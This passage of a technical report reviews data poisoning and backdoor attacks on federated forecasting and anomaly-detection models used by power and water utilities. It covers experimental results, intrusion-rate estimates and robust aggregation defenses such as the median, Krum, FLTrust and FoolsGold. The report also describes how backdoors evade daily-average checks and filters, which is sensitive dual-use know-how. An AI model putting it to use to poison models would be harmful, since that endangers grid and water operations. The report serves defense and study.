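Suppose that intruders had poisoned models at five utilities, and that each poisoning had a probability d of becoming known. If d were 0.9, the chance that all five remained unknown would be 1 in 100,000, so the absence of known cases would be strong evidence of safety. If d were 0.1, the chance would be about 59%, and the absence of known cases would be very weak evidence. Nobody has measured d for utilities. It may be fairly high for poisoning that makes a model worse overall, but it is probably low for a backdoor.

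The lack of known cases probably means that no one has poisoned a utility's federated model, because so few of these models exist. That inference is weaker for the forecasting models and anomaly detectors that utilities already train on their own data. There are many more of them, and intruders have spent months or years in networks like the ones that hold their training data. We would also expect about as few known cases whether or not anyone had tampered with these models. That doesn't mean hidden poisoning is common. No known campaign suggests that the intruders were interested in models, and those with a clear purpose aimed at sabotage, attention or a foothold for later.

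Checking for poisoning after an intrusion need not be expensive. A utility could keep a copy of the models and training records as they stood, compare a sample of the records with an independent source, and test the model on known cases before returning it to service. The record of known intrusions now mostly reflects what investigators had reason to look for. It would start to count as evidence of whether poisoning has occurred if even a few investigations made these checks and published the results.

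### How often might a participant be compromised?

In federated learning, one participant's weak security can put the others at risk, so the rate of intrusions matters even if no intruder has yet targeted a model. AI is probably pushing that rate up. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) summarizes an August warning by US agencies that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers in the United States, with water among the sectors named. CERT Polska thought that a language model had probably written most of the destructive program that intruders used against the manufacturer in the December attack.

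On 3 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in step with the number of newly discovered software flaws (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November, the agency reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. It added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and had gained mainly speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

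The American warning followed on 5 December. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reported AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). It singled out government and law enforcement, not power or water. Earlier that week, CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at infrastructure organizations, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

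Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026) describes a test by Frenos, a company that sells security to industrial plants. Frenos gave ten AI models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while the other published results ranged from 5.2% to 36.2%. The models only had to write plans, so the test does not show how many attacks would work against a real plant.

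There are few figures on how many utilities intruders reach. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) attributes its figure to the head of the NCSC, but other coverage gives a similar figure for a whole year, and the count includes all infrastructure, not just utilities. CISA's July count is more useful. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so 100 targeted systems would be about 0.2% of them in one bad month.

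That allows a rough calculation for a group of utilities that train a model together. If each of n participants has the same independent probability p of an intrusion, the probability of at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For twelve utilities and p = 0.002, this comes to about 2.4% for the month. If every month were as bad as July, it would be about 25% over a year, so the group's risk is considerable even though each member's looks negligible.

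These numbers could be too high or too low. CISA counted systems that attackers had targeted, including some they did not break into. An intruder in a pump controller has also not reached the computer that trains a model, although false readings from that pump could reach it. But CISA could count only the attacks it knew about, and an intrusion like Volt Typhoon's would have been missing from its total for years. Small water systems with exposed controllers are also not the most likely members of a training group, and big power companies attract more capable intruders.

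The least realistic assumption is that intrusions at different utilities are independent. The attackers in Minnesota reached more than 30 water systems in one campaign, and those in Poland damaged equipment at more than 30 farms on a single day. Utilities buy the same controllers and hire the same contractors, so neighbors often share weaknesses. For a given average rate of intrusion, this makes a group more likely to get through a year with none, but also more likely to have several members compromised at once. Having several members compromised at once is the bigger problem for a coordinator, because comparing participants with one another works only while most of them are honest. A consortium can reduce the problem a little by checking, when it chooses members, which of them share equipment, suppliers and remote-access arrangements.

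## How much can one corrupted participant distort a shared forecast?

If two households train a model together and one of them is corrupted, the error in the other's solar forecast can more than double. *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and tests several defenses. In the simplest defense that worked, each honest household retrained the shared model on its own records, which brought its errors back to normal or below. This worked so well that it is unclear how much the households gained from sharing a model.

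### The Karlsruhe experiment

The researchers used half-hourly meter readings from 2010 to 2013 for homes with rooftop solar panels in New South Wales, Australia. They used 20 of the dataset's 300 homes to limit computation. Their models forecast each home's electricity demand, solar output and net demand (demand minus solar output), which the grid or a battery has to supply.

Sievers and colleagues randomly split the 20 homes into groups of two, a size they chose as a stress test. Each group trained its own shared model, with one corrupted home and one honest one. The coordinator took a plain average of the two updates, so the corrupted home had half the influence. Training lasted three rounds because further rounds brought no improvement.

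The corrupted homes trained on false energy readings, a technique called data poisoning. Some of the readings were random, and others were structured to mislead the model. In a separate backdoor test, the corrupted home falsified its readings only at certain hours of the day.

The table shows how much the heaviest corruption tested raised the honest homes' RMSE above that of a clean shared model. Each cell gives the figure for random corruption first, then for structured corruption.

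| Forecast | Poisoning, all hours | Backdoor, chosen hours | Backdoor, other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 20% / 46% | 14% / 9% | 5% / 2% |
| Solar output | 41% / 131% | 18% / 48% | 17% / 25% |
| Net demand | 27% / 27% | 24% / 26% | 4% / 4% |

For net demand, structured poisoning raised the error by 49% in another run, so the 27% in the table is not an upper limit.

These figures are averages over two kinds of neural network, one of which was less vulnerable. Structured poisoning raised the solar forecast error by 152% with a simple network and by 109% with a "mixture of experts," which combines several small networks and learns how much to rely on each. For demand, the increases were 62% and 38%. Choosing a less vulnerable model is therefore a partial defense, and it doesn't require the coordinator to see any more information.

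Errors for honest homes rose in 93% of cases under random poisoning and 97% under structured poisoning. The corrupted homes' own forecasts usually got worse by a similar amount, for example by 128% for solar, because they received the same averaged model. A coordinator therefore can't identify the corrupted homes by looking for the worst forecasts.

### Why solar forecasts suffered more

Sievers and colleagues suggest that solar forecasts are more vulnerable than demand forecasts because solar output is similar across homes. Panels in the same region get similar sunlight, so a false pattern learned from one home also fits the others. Demand depends on when each household cooks, washes and goes out, so a false pattern carries over less well. The researchers consider this explanation likely but did not test it separately.

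If they are right, anyone forming a training group faces a trade-off, because participants with similar data have the most to learn from one another but also pass on errors most easily.

The gap between the 131% increase in solar error and the 46% increase in demand error comes partly from the clean solar forecasts' lower starting RMSE, 0.068 against 0.116. Structured poisoning added 0.089 to the solar error and 0.053 to the demand error. The solar increase was therefore about 1.7 times as large in absolute terms, but almost three times as large in percentage terms. After poisoning, the two forecasts were about equally bad, at 0.157 and 0.169. The comparison between solar and demand is rough because the researchers rescaled the readings before training.

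### What a daily average would miss

The backdoor did less damage than the poisoning but would be harder to notice. For demand and net demand, errors outside the chosen hours rose by 5% at most. Under structured corruption, demand error rose by 9% in the chosen hours and by about 2% over the whole day, the latter a rough estimate from the hourly figures. An operator who tracked only the daily average would probably attribute a 2% rise to the weather.

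The solar backdoor was less stealthy because it raised errors by up to 25% even in the hours it did not target. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that random corruption had only a limited effect as a backdoor. In the new study, structured corruption harmed solar forecasts far more than random corruption did, but harmed demand forecasts slightly less.

Operators can look for this kind of damage by tracking forecast errors separately for each hour and for other conditions that matter to them, instead of relying on one overall score. This takes little effort because they already have the forecasts and the actual readings.

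### Which defenses worked

Sievers and colleagues tested three defenses separately and then together.

- **Larger groups.** Five homes trained together instead of two, still with one corrupted home in each group, so its share of the average fell from a half to a fifth.
- **Weighting by validation error.** The coordinator gave less weight to updates that produced poor forecasts on validation data, which are records kept out of training.
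- **Local retraining.** Each honest home trained the model it received further on its own records before using it.

Weighting replaces the plain average with this one:

w = Σ α_k w_k / Σ α_k

Here w_k is participant k's list of parameters, as before, and α_k is the weight the coordinator assigns to it. If the honest home in a pair has a weight of 1 and the corrupted home has a weight of 0.1, the corrupted home's share of the average falls from 50% to about 9%.

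The next table shows the honest homes' error after poisoning, relative to a clean shared model in groups of two. A negative figure means the forecast was better than the clean one. Random corruption again comes first and structured corruption second.

| Defense | Electricity demand | Solar output | Net demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20% / +46% | +41% / +131% | +27% / +27% |
| Groups of five | +3% / +1% | +19% / +35% | +6% / +9% |
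| Weighting by validation error | +17% / +4% | +17% / +2% | +23% / +4% |
| Local retraining | −11% / −11% | −1% / −2% | −13% / −13% |
| All three | −17% / −17% | +2% / +1% | −18% / −18% |

In larger groups, demand forecasts nearly recovered, but structured corruption still raised solar error by 35%. That is somewhat less than the roughly 52% expected if the 131% increase had shrunk in proportion to the corrupted home's share of the group. But the 35% is measured against clean groups of two. A clean group of five might forecast better than a clean pair, in which case the poisoning did more damage in the larger groups than the table shows.

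Weighting worked well against structured corruption but poorly against random corruption, which Sievers and colleagues think was harder to identify. It did even less against the backdoor. In the targeted hours, the net demand error was 21% to 28% above normal, about the same as with no defense. This is probably because a backdoor changes only a few hours and so hardly affects the overall validation error, which determines the weights.

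Weighting also depends on validation data that the coordinator can trust. The paper's method calls for a trusted validation set, but its description of the experiment mentions validation error calculated locally. A real coordinator could not rely on the score a dishonest participant reports for itself, so it would need its own measurements. A grid operator might have these, but an outside software company would not. The coordinator would also have to see each participant's update, which secure aggregation prevents. Rules that compare updates, such as the median or Krum, need an honest majority, which a group of two cannot have if one member is corrupted.

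Local retraining did best of the three defenses used alone. It also removed the backdoor, leaving errors in the chosen hours between 0% and 4% below normal. It runs on the participant's own computers, so it works alongside secure aggregation and does not require the coordinator to recognize a bad update. But it can correct only what the participant's own records cover, so a utility that joined a group because it had few records would have the least to retrain with.

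### Is the shared model worth having?

After retraining, the models were almost equally accurate under either kind of corruption. For solar, the errors before retraining were 0.095 with random poisoning and 0.157 with structured poisoning; afterward they were 0.0667 and 0.0666. If retraining removed nearly all the effects of the poisoning, it may also have removed much of what the honest participants had learned from one another.

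Sievers and colleagues don't report the two comparisons that would settle this. One is with a home that trained only on its own data from the start, and the other is with a clean shared model that each home then retrained.

Some indirect evidence suggests that sharing helped. With all three defenses, the errors for demand and net demand were both about 7% lower than with retraining alone. The larger groups are the most likely reason, since a better shared model gave each home a better starting point. For solar, the combination did about 3% worse than retraining alone.

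Bose, Zhang and Kim (2024), in *Addressing Heterogeneity in Federated Load Forecasting with Personalization Layers*, made the more direct comparison, although with no corrupted participants. They used a partly simulated dataset of commercial buildings and ran separate experiments for California, Illinois and New York, with 12 buildings in each. They tested three versions of their model: one where the buildings shared all the parameters, one where they shared none and trained alone, and one where they shared the part that processes the sequence of past readings but kept the part that produces the forecast private. The partly shared version had the lowest errors in all three states, so the buildings gained something from joining.

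The gain had limits. Bose and colleagues divided each forecast's total error by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last known reading. In California, every version scored above 1, meaning that the naive forecast was better.

Keeping part of the model private should also limit the damage a corrupted participant can do, because that participant can influence only the shared part. Bose and colleagues did not test this, and the shared part could still be poisoned.

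A utility considering a training group should first train a model on its own data and compare it with a locally retrained version of the shared model. If the shared model is only a percent or two better, the gain is probably not worth the risk of poisoning. A utility with short records or new equipment might reasonably join anyway.

### One corrupted participant in ten

Half the participants is a large share to corrupt. In a consortium of twelve equally weighted utilities, one member has about 8% of the influence. But federated averaging weights members by dataset size, so a single large utility could easily have more than half of it. The Karlsruhe setup would then be a fair model of a break-in at that utility.

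*A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (2022) describes standard federated learning as vulnerable to faulty or malicious participants. Its defense has participants send only a coarse version of their updates, which limits how far any one of them can move the model.

Qureshi and colleagues also studied poisoned federated load forecasts in 2022. According to Sievers and colleagues, even simple corruption substantially reduced accuracy. *Data Poisoning*, a 2024 review of such attacks on power grids by Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, describes the defense that Qureshi's group proposed, in which the coordinator clusters participants' updates to find the corrupted ones.

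The most dramatic result comes from Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Federated Learning*. They used hourly demand data for ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, and divided the records among ten participants. They scored the forecasts by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a share of the true value:

MAPE = (100 / n) Σ |A_i − P_i| / A_i

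A_i is the actual demand in hour i, P_i is the forecast for that hour and n is the number of hours. If demand is 10,000 megawatts and the forecast is 9,800, the error for that hour is 2%. One corrupted participant raised the average MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) from 1.4% to 92%.

No control room would use a forecast that far off. Even at the lowest hourly demand in the data, about 7,300 megawatts, a 92% error would be about 6,700 megawatts. Any test before the model went into service would catch the problem, so the attack would mainly deprive the group of a working model. The smaller errors in the Karlsruhe study would be more dangerous, because a utility might keep using the forecast.

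The difference in scale probably comes from where the corruption entered. In Karlsruhe, the corrupted homes trained normally on false readings. Manzoor and colleagues corrupted the update itself, which need not resemble anything real training would produce.

The researchers then varied how long participants trained between exchanges, keeping the total amount of training the same. When participants trained ten times as long between exchanges, with a tenth as many rounds, the error under attack fell from 92% to 4.3%. They attribute this to the corrupted participant having fewer chances to contribute and the honest ones having longer to overwrite its influence with their own data. The second effect is also why local retraining works. Most of the improvement came from the first few extra passes over the local data, and the remaining error was still about three times the error without an attack.

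*Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting* (Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues, 2024), by a partly overlapping group of researchers, compares ordinary federated learning with a version that has no coordinator, in which participants pass models directly to one another. On three US datasets, with poisoned data in both setups, the errors were 6.1%, 18.5% and 10.2% with a coordinator and 0.5%, 4.3% and 0.7% without one.

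Some of the apparent advantage of doing without a coordinator may have nothing to do with poisoning. The poisoned model's 0.7% error without a coordinator is for the ComEd data, and in the other study a clean model with a coordinator had an error of 1.4% on the same data. A poisoned model is unlikely to have half the error of a clean one unless the two setups differed in other ways. Without a coordinator, there is also no central place to check updates, so every participant would have to check what it receives.

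### From one home's forecast to the grid's

None of these experiments simulated a grid, so the percentages don't show what a poisoned forecast would do to dispatch or reserves. Most of the experiments also scored each participant's forecast separately, while a grid operator or an aggregator cares about the total.

If forecasts for 100 homes are each typically off by 0.5 kilowatts and the errors are independent, the total will typically be off by about 5 kilowatts (0.5 × √100), because some errors cancel. If a poisoned model pushes every forecast off by 0.5 kilowatts in the same direction, the total will be off by 50 kilowatts. Sievers and colleagues argue that biases from a compromised model would accumulate in this way, but RMSE ignores the direction of an error and they did not report totals. A 46% increase in each home's error could therefore matter a great deal to a grid operator or hardly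 at all.

The researchers also list several limits of their study. Their structured corruption assumed an attacker with detailed knowledge of a similar model and similar data, which a real attacker might lack. But they did not test several corrupted participants working together, which could do more harm. All the data came from broadly similar homes in one region, while real participants would differ more and would sometimes drop out.

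### Poisoned forecasts without federation

A utility that trains alone can have its forecasts poisoned too. Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, tested this on data from a public forecasting competition, using a simple statistical model and a neural network. They falsified the load records, the temperature records or both. According to Agah and colleagues, all three attacks worked, even when software screened the data for anomalies. Utilities often get weather data from an outside service, so they need to check those records as carefully as their own. Agah and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues, who poisoned the environmental data used to predict a power plant's output.

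Better forecasting methods can also help. *Electric load forecasting under False Data Injection Attacks using deep learning* (Moradzadeh, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that does not use federated learning. It was more accurate than the methods it was compared with, both on data with ordinary noise and on data falsified to escape notice.

Agah and colleagues note that federated learning reduces the effect of any one contaminated participant but gives attackers more places to start an attack. A utility that trains alone has no honest participants to dilute the false records, but its staff can check the training records directly, which a federated coordinator cannot do. None of these studies tested the same corruption on both a pooled and a federated model, so it remains unclear which is safer. Agah and colleagues found much less research on poisoning power-grid models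 than on deceiving finished ones, which they attribute to a common assumption that training is secure.

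## Can the coordinator filter out corrupted contributions?

A coordinator can filter out a corrupted contribution if the honest ones look alike and the corrupted one does not. But honest contributions often differ because utilities own different equipment, serve different customers and have seen different faults, so one from a utility with unusual equipment can look much like a corrupted one.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single corrupted participant can prevent training from succeeding under any rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights, including the plain average. Researchers have therefore designed other aggregation rules. Some compare the participants with one another, some limit how much each can contribute, and one compares them with data that the coordinator trusts.

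### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five utilities with equal weight propose changes to one parameter. Four honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and a corrupted one sends 5.0. Including the corrupted value raises the mean from 1.0 to 1.8.

The coordinate-wise median uses the middle value of each parameter instead of the mean. Here the sorted values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the corrupted utility had sent 500 instead of 5.0.

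The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it for each parameter as:

g = Σ x / ((1 − 2β) m)

Here m is the number of participants, β is the share of values the coordinator discards at each end, and the sum covers the remaining values. With five utilities and β = 0.2, the coordinator drops 0.9 and 5.0 and gets (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3, or about 1.03. For the method to work, β must be at least as large as the corrupted share, which must be below half. The coordinator therefore has to guess that share in advance, and in this example it discards 40% of the values even if everyone is honest.

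Yin and colleagues also worked out how well any rule could do. For a simple class of models, with n records per participant and a corrupted share α, the error cannot fall below roughly:

α / √n + 1 / √(nm)

Adding participants shrinks the 1 / √(nm) term. The α / √n term shrinks only if the corrupted share (α) falls or each participant brings more records (n), so a larger consortium does not reduce it when the number of corrupted participants grows in proportion.

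Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of one parameter at a time. If the coordinator expects at most f corrupted participants out of n, it gives each update V_i this score:

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖²

The sum covers the n − f − 2 updates closest to V_i, and ‖V_i − V_j‖ is the distance between two updates. The coordinator uses the update with the lowest score as the new shared update. With five utilities and f = 1, each score is the sum of two squared distances. The utilities at 1.0 score 0.01, those at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the corrupted one scores 31.21, so Krum picks 1.0.

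Krum's guarantee holds only if n is greater than 2f + 2, so a consortium needs at least five members to tolerate one corrupted participant, and one with twelve members can tolerate four. Krum also keeps only one participant's update per round, which discards most of what the others learned. Multi-Krum removes the f updates with the highest scores and averages the rest, which gives 1.0 here. It is popular because it works better in practice, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues first proved that it is robust only in 2026, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

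### Limits on size, a trusted reference and suspicious similarity

Norm clipping shrinks any update that is too large. An update's norm is its overall length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In the version that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested, the coordinator sets a limit M and replaces each update Δ with:

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

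Updates within the limit are unchanged. With M = 1.5, the corrupted 5.0 becomes 1.5 and the average of the five utilities falls from 1.8 to 1.1. Clipping reduces a corrupted participant's influence but doesn't remove it, and the coordinator doesn't have to decide who is corrupted.

Sun and colleagues tested a limit on the norm of each update, using digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round, one of them corrupted. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the model's ordinary accuracy. A limit that is too low cuts valuable updates and makes the model less accurate, according to *Multi-Objective Optimization for Privacy-Utility Balance in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025).

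Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the coordinator a small clean dataset of its own. In every round, the coordinator trains on this reference set and treats the result, g₀, as a guide. It then does three things with each participant's update g:

1. It measures how closely g points in the same direction as g₀, using their cosine similarity, c = (g · g₀) / (‖g‖ ‖g₀‖). This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The trust score is c, or 0 if c is negative.
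2. It rescales g to the same length as g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

If g₀ is (3, 4), an update of (6, 8) points the same way, so it scores 1 and shrinks to (3, 4). An update of (0, 5) scores 0.8. An update of (4, −3) is at a right angle to g₀ and scores 0, which removes it.

FLTrust does not need an honest majority, which is an advantage for small consortia, but its reference set must be free of poison and reasonably similar to the participants' data as a whole. Even then, a utility with a rare type of breaker may get a low score simply because the reference set contains only common types.

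FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates are too similar. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced it as a defense against an attacker who controls several participants and uses them for the same purpose. The coordinator adds up each participant's past updates and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. Each participant's weight starts as 1 minus its highest similarity to any other participant, with a correction to protect honest participants that happen to resemble corrupted ones. The coordinator then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes the others toward 0 or 1.

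Suppose two participants have a similarity of 0.95 with each other, and a third participant's highest similarity with anyone is 0.2. Their starting weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8, which become about 0.06, 0.06 and 1 after rescaling.

FoolsGold could help if one intruder takes over several members of a consortium, as the attackers in Minnesota did with more than 30 water systems. In tests on two image datasets with five cooperating corrupted participants, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, even when the honest participants had similar data. But FoolsGold did worst against a single corrupted participant, because it looks for participants whose contributions resemble each other. In one such test, on network traffic data, it wrongly penalized an honest participant. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a rule such as Multi-Krum.

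The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes. A dozen utilities make 66 pairs, but 10,000 household meters would make about 50 million.

### When the unusual utility is honest

Now suppose that the 5.0 comes from an honest utility, the only one of the five with clean-air circuit breakers. The median is still 1.0, the trimmed mean is still 1.03, and Krum and Multi-Krum still ignore the fifth utility. Clipping still cuts its contribution from 5.0 to 1.5. The coordinator cannot tell from the five numbers whether it has stopped an attack or suppressed an honest member's contribution.

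The plain average of 1.8 would not suit anyone in this example either. But a real model has many parameters and can learn how both types of breaker behave if the coordinator keeps the updates about the rarer type. If the coordinator filters them out, the utility with clean-air breakers receives a model that fits everyone else's equipment, and the other members learn nothing about a type they may buy later.

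The central difficulty in filtering is that utilities join a group to learn from records they don't have themselves. The more a member's records differ from the rest, the more the others can learn from them, but the more that member's contributions look like outliers. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in federated learning generally, where participants with rare data may be critical to a model that works widely, yet the usual methods undervalue or exclude them.

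The guarantees for these rules rest on assumptions that exclude this problem. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates come from the same distribution, and Yin and colleagues assume the same of the participants' data. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes the rules' robustness without that assumption as unclear. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) reports that existing rules failed on realistically uneven data even with no attacker present. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested several rules on uneven image data with ten participants, three of them corrupted. It reports that in the worst case the established rules often did no better than random guessing, though its own rule performed better.

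*LEAN* (2026) is a federated method for participants with poor connections and uneven data. It assumes that all participants are honest so that it doesn't have to tell corrupted ones from unusual ones.

The main remedies mix the updates before applying a robust rule. In bucketing, the coordinator randomly sorts the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies the median or Krum to the group averages. The averages differ less than the individual updates, so unusual data are more likely to influence the result. However, one corrupted update can spoil its whole group. With twelve utilities in groups of two, two corrupted utilities (17%) could spoil two of the six averages (33%).

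*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) instead proposes nearest-neighbor mixing, which averages each update with the ones most similar to it. In its experiments, this estimated the true average more accurately than bucketing did. Both methods require more computation and can lower the share of corrupted participants that a rule tolerates, according to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026).

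Another option is to train separate models for groups of similar utilities, which Ghosh and Mittal recommend anyway for equipment that works differently. The members of each group would look more alike, but there would be fewer of them. Krum's guarantee does not cover a group of four, and the median of three values can withstand only one corrupted value.

Before the model goes into service, a consortium can find out whose contributions a robust rule would suppress. It could train the model once with the plain average and once with the robust rule, using records that every member has checked, and compare the errors for each member separately. If one utility's forecasts get much worse under the robust rule, its data are probably unusual, and the consortium can decide how to handle that before it has to wonder whether the utility is corrupted.

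### What secure aggregation hides

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum, FLTrust and FoolsGold all require the coordinator to see each participant's update, but secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates. Fung and colleagues explicitly assume that secure aggregation is not used, and Cao and colleagues assume the server has full access to every update.

Giving up secure aggregation would weaken participants' privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that someone who obtains an update can reconstruct the electricity consumption data behind it. Dong and colleagues use a form of secure aggregation in which each participant splits its update into pieces that look random and sends them to several outside servers. Three servers are enough, but organizations with conflicting interests should run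 them so that they are unlikely to pool the pieces. They also warn that each sum of updates should cover more than two participants, because with only two, each could subtract its own update and see the other's.

That sets a minimum for the compromise in Google's system, where the server sees totals for groups of participants. Twelve utilities could form four groups of three, and the coordinator could take the median of the four averages. This is in effect bucketing, and it has the same weakness. Two corrupted utilities in different groups would spoil two of the four averages, so the uncorrupted averages would no longer be a majority.

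Norm clipping may be easier to reconcile with privacy because it doesn't require comparing participants' updates. Each participant could clip its own update before masking it, but the coordinator would have to trust even corrupted participants to do so. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a participant prove that a number lies within agreed limits without revealing it. At the time, they considered it an open problem to combine these proofs efficiently with secure aggregation.

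Such a proof can assure the coordinator that no update in the sum exceeds the limit. With twelve equally weighted members, each could then contribute at most a twelfth of the limit to the average. The proof cannot show that an update came from honest training or that the underlying records are true, and false readings can produce an update of normal size. The limit would also restrict the contribution of the honest utility with clean-air breakers.

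Other designs inspect the updates while keeping them hidden from the coordinator. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) proposes a secure aggregation scheme meant to withstand corrupted participants. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) describes another. In tests on image data with varying degrees of unevenness, it was about as robust as its counterparts without cryptography. If that result carries over to utilities, the cryptography reduces robustness only slightly, but the problem with unusual members remains.

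Some privacy methods keep the server from inspecting individual updates. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026), for example, combines secure aggregation with random noise that participants add to their updates. Utilities that choose such a method will need defenses that work without inspection, such as the local retraining that did best in the Karlsruhe study.

### Tests on disturbances and intrusions

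The best results for the median on grid data come from a test where its main assumption held. *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* (2025) describes ten simulated microgrids that trained a model to recognize 17 types of electrical signal, such as voltage dips and flicker. Without corruption, the model was 96% accurate. In one test with four corrupted microgrids, accuracy was 42.67% with plain averaging and 90.85% with the median. In another, a single corrupted microgrid reduced accuracy with plain averaging to 5.88%, the same as random guessing among the 17 types.

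But the researchers divided the data evenly, so all ten microgrids had the same mix of signals. They suggest grouping similar microgrids when the mix differs. Their results show that the median is a strong defense when participants have similar data, but they are little evidence of how well it would work in a real consortium, where the data may differ.

Different sites see different attacks, so intrusion detectors tend to have uneven data. In the experiment by Thwe and colleagues, this unevenness sharply reduced recall even without poisoning. *SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) added corrupted participants to a similarly uneven setting, in which 20 participants trained a detector on traffic from internet-connected devices, and varied the corrupted share from 10% to 50%.

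In the proposed system, participants encrypt their updates, so the server can add them up but not read them. A trusted auditor looks for participants whose updates behave abnormally over time and excludes them. Each participant also keeps the final part of the model private and adapts it to its own traffic. The table shows accuracy when the data is very uneven.

| Corruption | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | SecureDyn-FL |
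|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 96.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Normal traffic mislabeled | 97.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% | 96.7% |
| Attacks mislabeled | 91.5% | 51.8% | 73.8% | 97.2% |
| Both mislabeled | 81.9% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 96.0% |
| Oversized updates | 45.1% | 45.1% | 45.4% | 97.1% |

With mislabeled data, the plain average did much better than two rules designed to resist corruption. Soomro and colleagues think the honest majority diluted the false labels. The uneven data may also have led the robust rules to discard honest updates, as in the example with five utilities. A second uneven split, in which half the participants had no attacks in their data, gave similar results.

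When participants mislabeled normal traffic, the detector trained with the trimmed mean had an F-score of 0.63 and 46% accuracy. That is about what a detector would get by calling everything an attack if 46% of the traffic were attacks, and it would swamp a control room with false alarms. When participants mislabeled attacks, the F-score was 0, meaning the detector caught no attacks.

The comparison has weaknesses. FLTrust shortens every oversized update to the length of its reference, so its 45.4% in the last row is surprising and may be due to the reference set or the researchers' implementation. The trimmed mean has no guarantee when half the participants are corrupted. Some of the curves comparing SecureDyn-FL with other intrusion detectors are synthetic, drawn from the final accuracies those systems' developers reported.

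Soomro and colleagues also left out corrupted participants that cooperate, attackers that adapt to the defense, and a dishonest auditor. Rules tested only against simple corruption often do worse against an informed attacker, so the 96% to 97% result is probably close to a best case.

*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) combines participants' models by voting instead of averaging. Each of three participants trained 100 decision trees, which are models that classify traffic through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the coordinator pooled all 300 trees to vote on each classification. When one participant mislabeled up to 60% of its training data, the pooled model's accuracy never changed by more than 0.02 percentage points, because the 200 trees from the two honest participants outvoted the other 100.

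The accuracy of the corrupted participant's own model fell far more, from 99.96% to 84.33% on a shared test set. Muallem and colleagues suggest that a coordinator could find corrupted participants by testing each one's model on such a set. This seems more promising for utilities than looking for unusual updates, because a test set can deliberately include data from rare equipment. It would still require a trustworthy test set and access to each participant's model, and it would probably miss a backdoor.

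The experiment was a single run with one corrupted participant, and the researchers left Krum and the median for future work. According to a 2026 review they cite, existing research on federated intrusion detection does not test for corrupted participants. SecureDyn-FL shows that this is no longer quite true, but neither that study nor this experiment used traffic from a utility's control network.

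## What happens to a poisoned anomaly detector, and do physical checks help?

A poisoned anomaly detector can stop reporting certain attacks while its overall score stays the same. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) showed this with records from water systems in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* and tested a defense. The defense lets participants contribute to the shared model only if their training records agree with the physics of tanks and pumps. It removed 78% of the damage on one small test plant, but it offers little protection where a plant has few meters.

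The median, Krum and similar filters examine the updates that participants send, while a physical check examines the records used to compute those updates, which the coordinator in federated learning normally doesn't see.

### How false records dull a detector

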